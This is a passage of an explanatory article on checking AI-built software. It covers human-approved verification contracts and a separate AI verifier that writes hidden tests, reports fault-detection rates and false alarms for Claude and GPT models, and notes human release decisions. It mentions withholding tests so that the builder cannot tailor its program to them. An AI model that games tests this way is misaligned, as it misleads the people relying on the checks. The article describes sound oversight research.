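Krentsel and colleagues propose the loop but don't report a trial of it. It also depends on somebody noticing a failure, which is hard when the program returns wrong results without signaling an error. For some systems, even one failure in use is too dangerous, such as a missile-warning system mistaking the moon for an attack. The proposal therefore emphasizes simulation, isolation and gradual release.

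### Human approval of a verification contract

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) want people to settle more before an agent writes any code. Their verification contract lists, for each requirement, specific claims that somebody could prove false and the evidence needed to support them. For a document storage service, one claim is that no user can retrieve another user's document by searching, listing or exporting. The contract also records open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything. An AI model can draft the contract, but a person has to approve it.

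A separate AI verifier then writes tests from the specification before it sees the program, and adds more after reading the code. The agent that built the program receives examples of failures but never the tests, so it can't tailor the program to them. Finally, a person reads a report of what the verifier did and didn't establish, and decides whether to release the software.

Sion and April tested the separate verifier on three small services, each built five times by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The builder's programs passed all the hidden tests, so the comparison used 46 faults planted in reference versions. The builder's own tests caught 85.1% of them on average. Tests written by a second copy of the same model, which hadn't seen the builder's conversation, caught 95.4%. GPT-5.5 in the same role also caught 85.1%, but the study used only one model from each company, so it can't separate the benefit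 of a different provider from the ability of the particular model.

The verifier, a second copy of Claude, was also better than the builder at noticing what the specification left open. The researchers had deliberately left five points unsettled in one service's specification, including whether the rule to ignore capitalization applied beyond the basic Latin alphabet. When the verifier worked from the specification before seeing the code, it raised that question in most runs. The builder never raised it, and neither of them raised the question about administrators.

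More tests also meant more false alarms. When used as an automatic gate, the verifier's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Correcting a fault in the researchers' own test software reduced the number to 8. Some of the remaining tests required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that a computer can't encode. A person would have to decide whether such a test or the program was right.

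The study didn't test the contract itself. Sion and April gave the verifiers the specification directly, and no person approved a contract or read a final report. Experts have missed serious omissions in formal specifications. People may judge a list of concrete claims more reliably, but testing this would take an experiment with real users.
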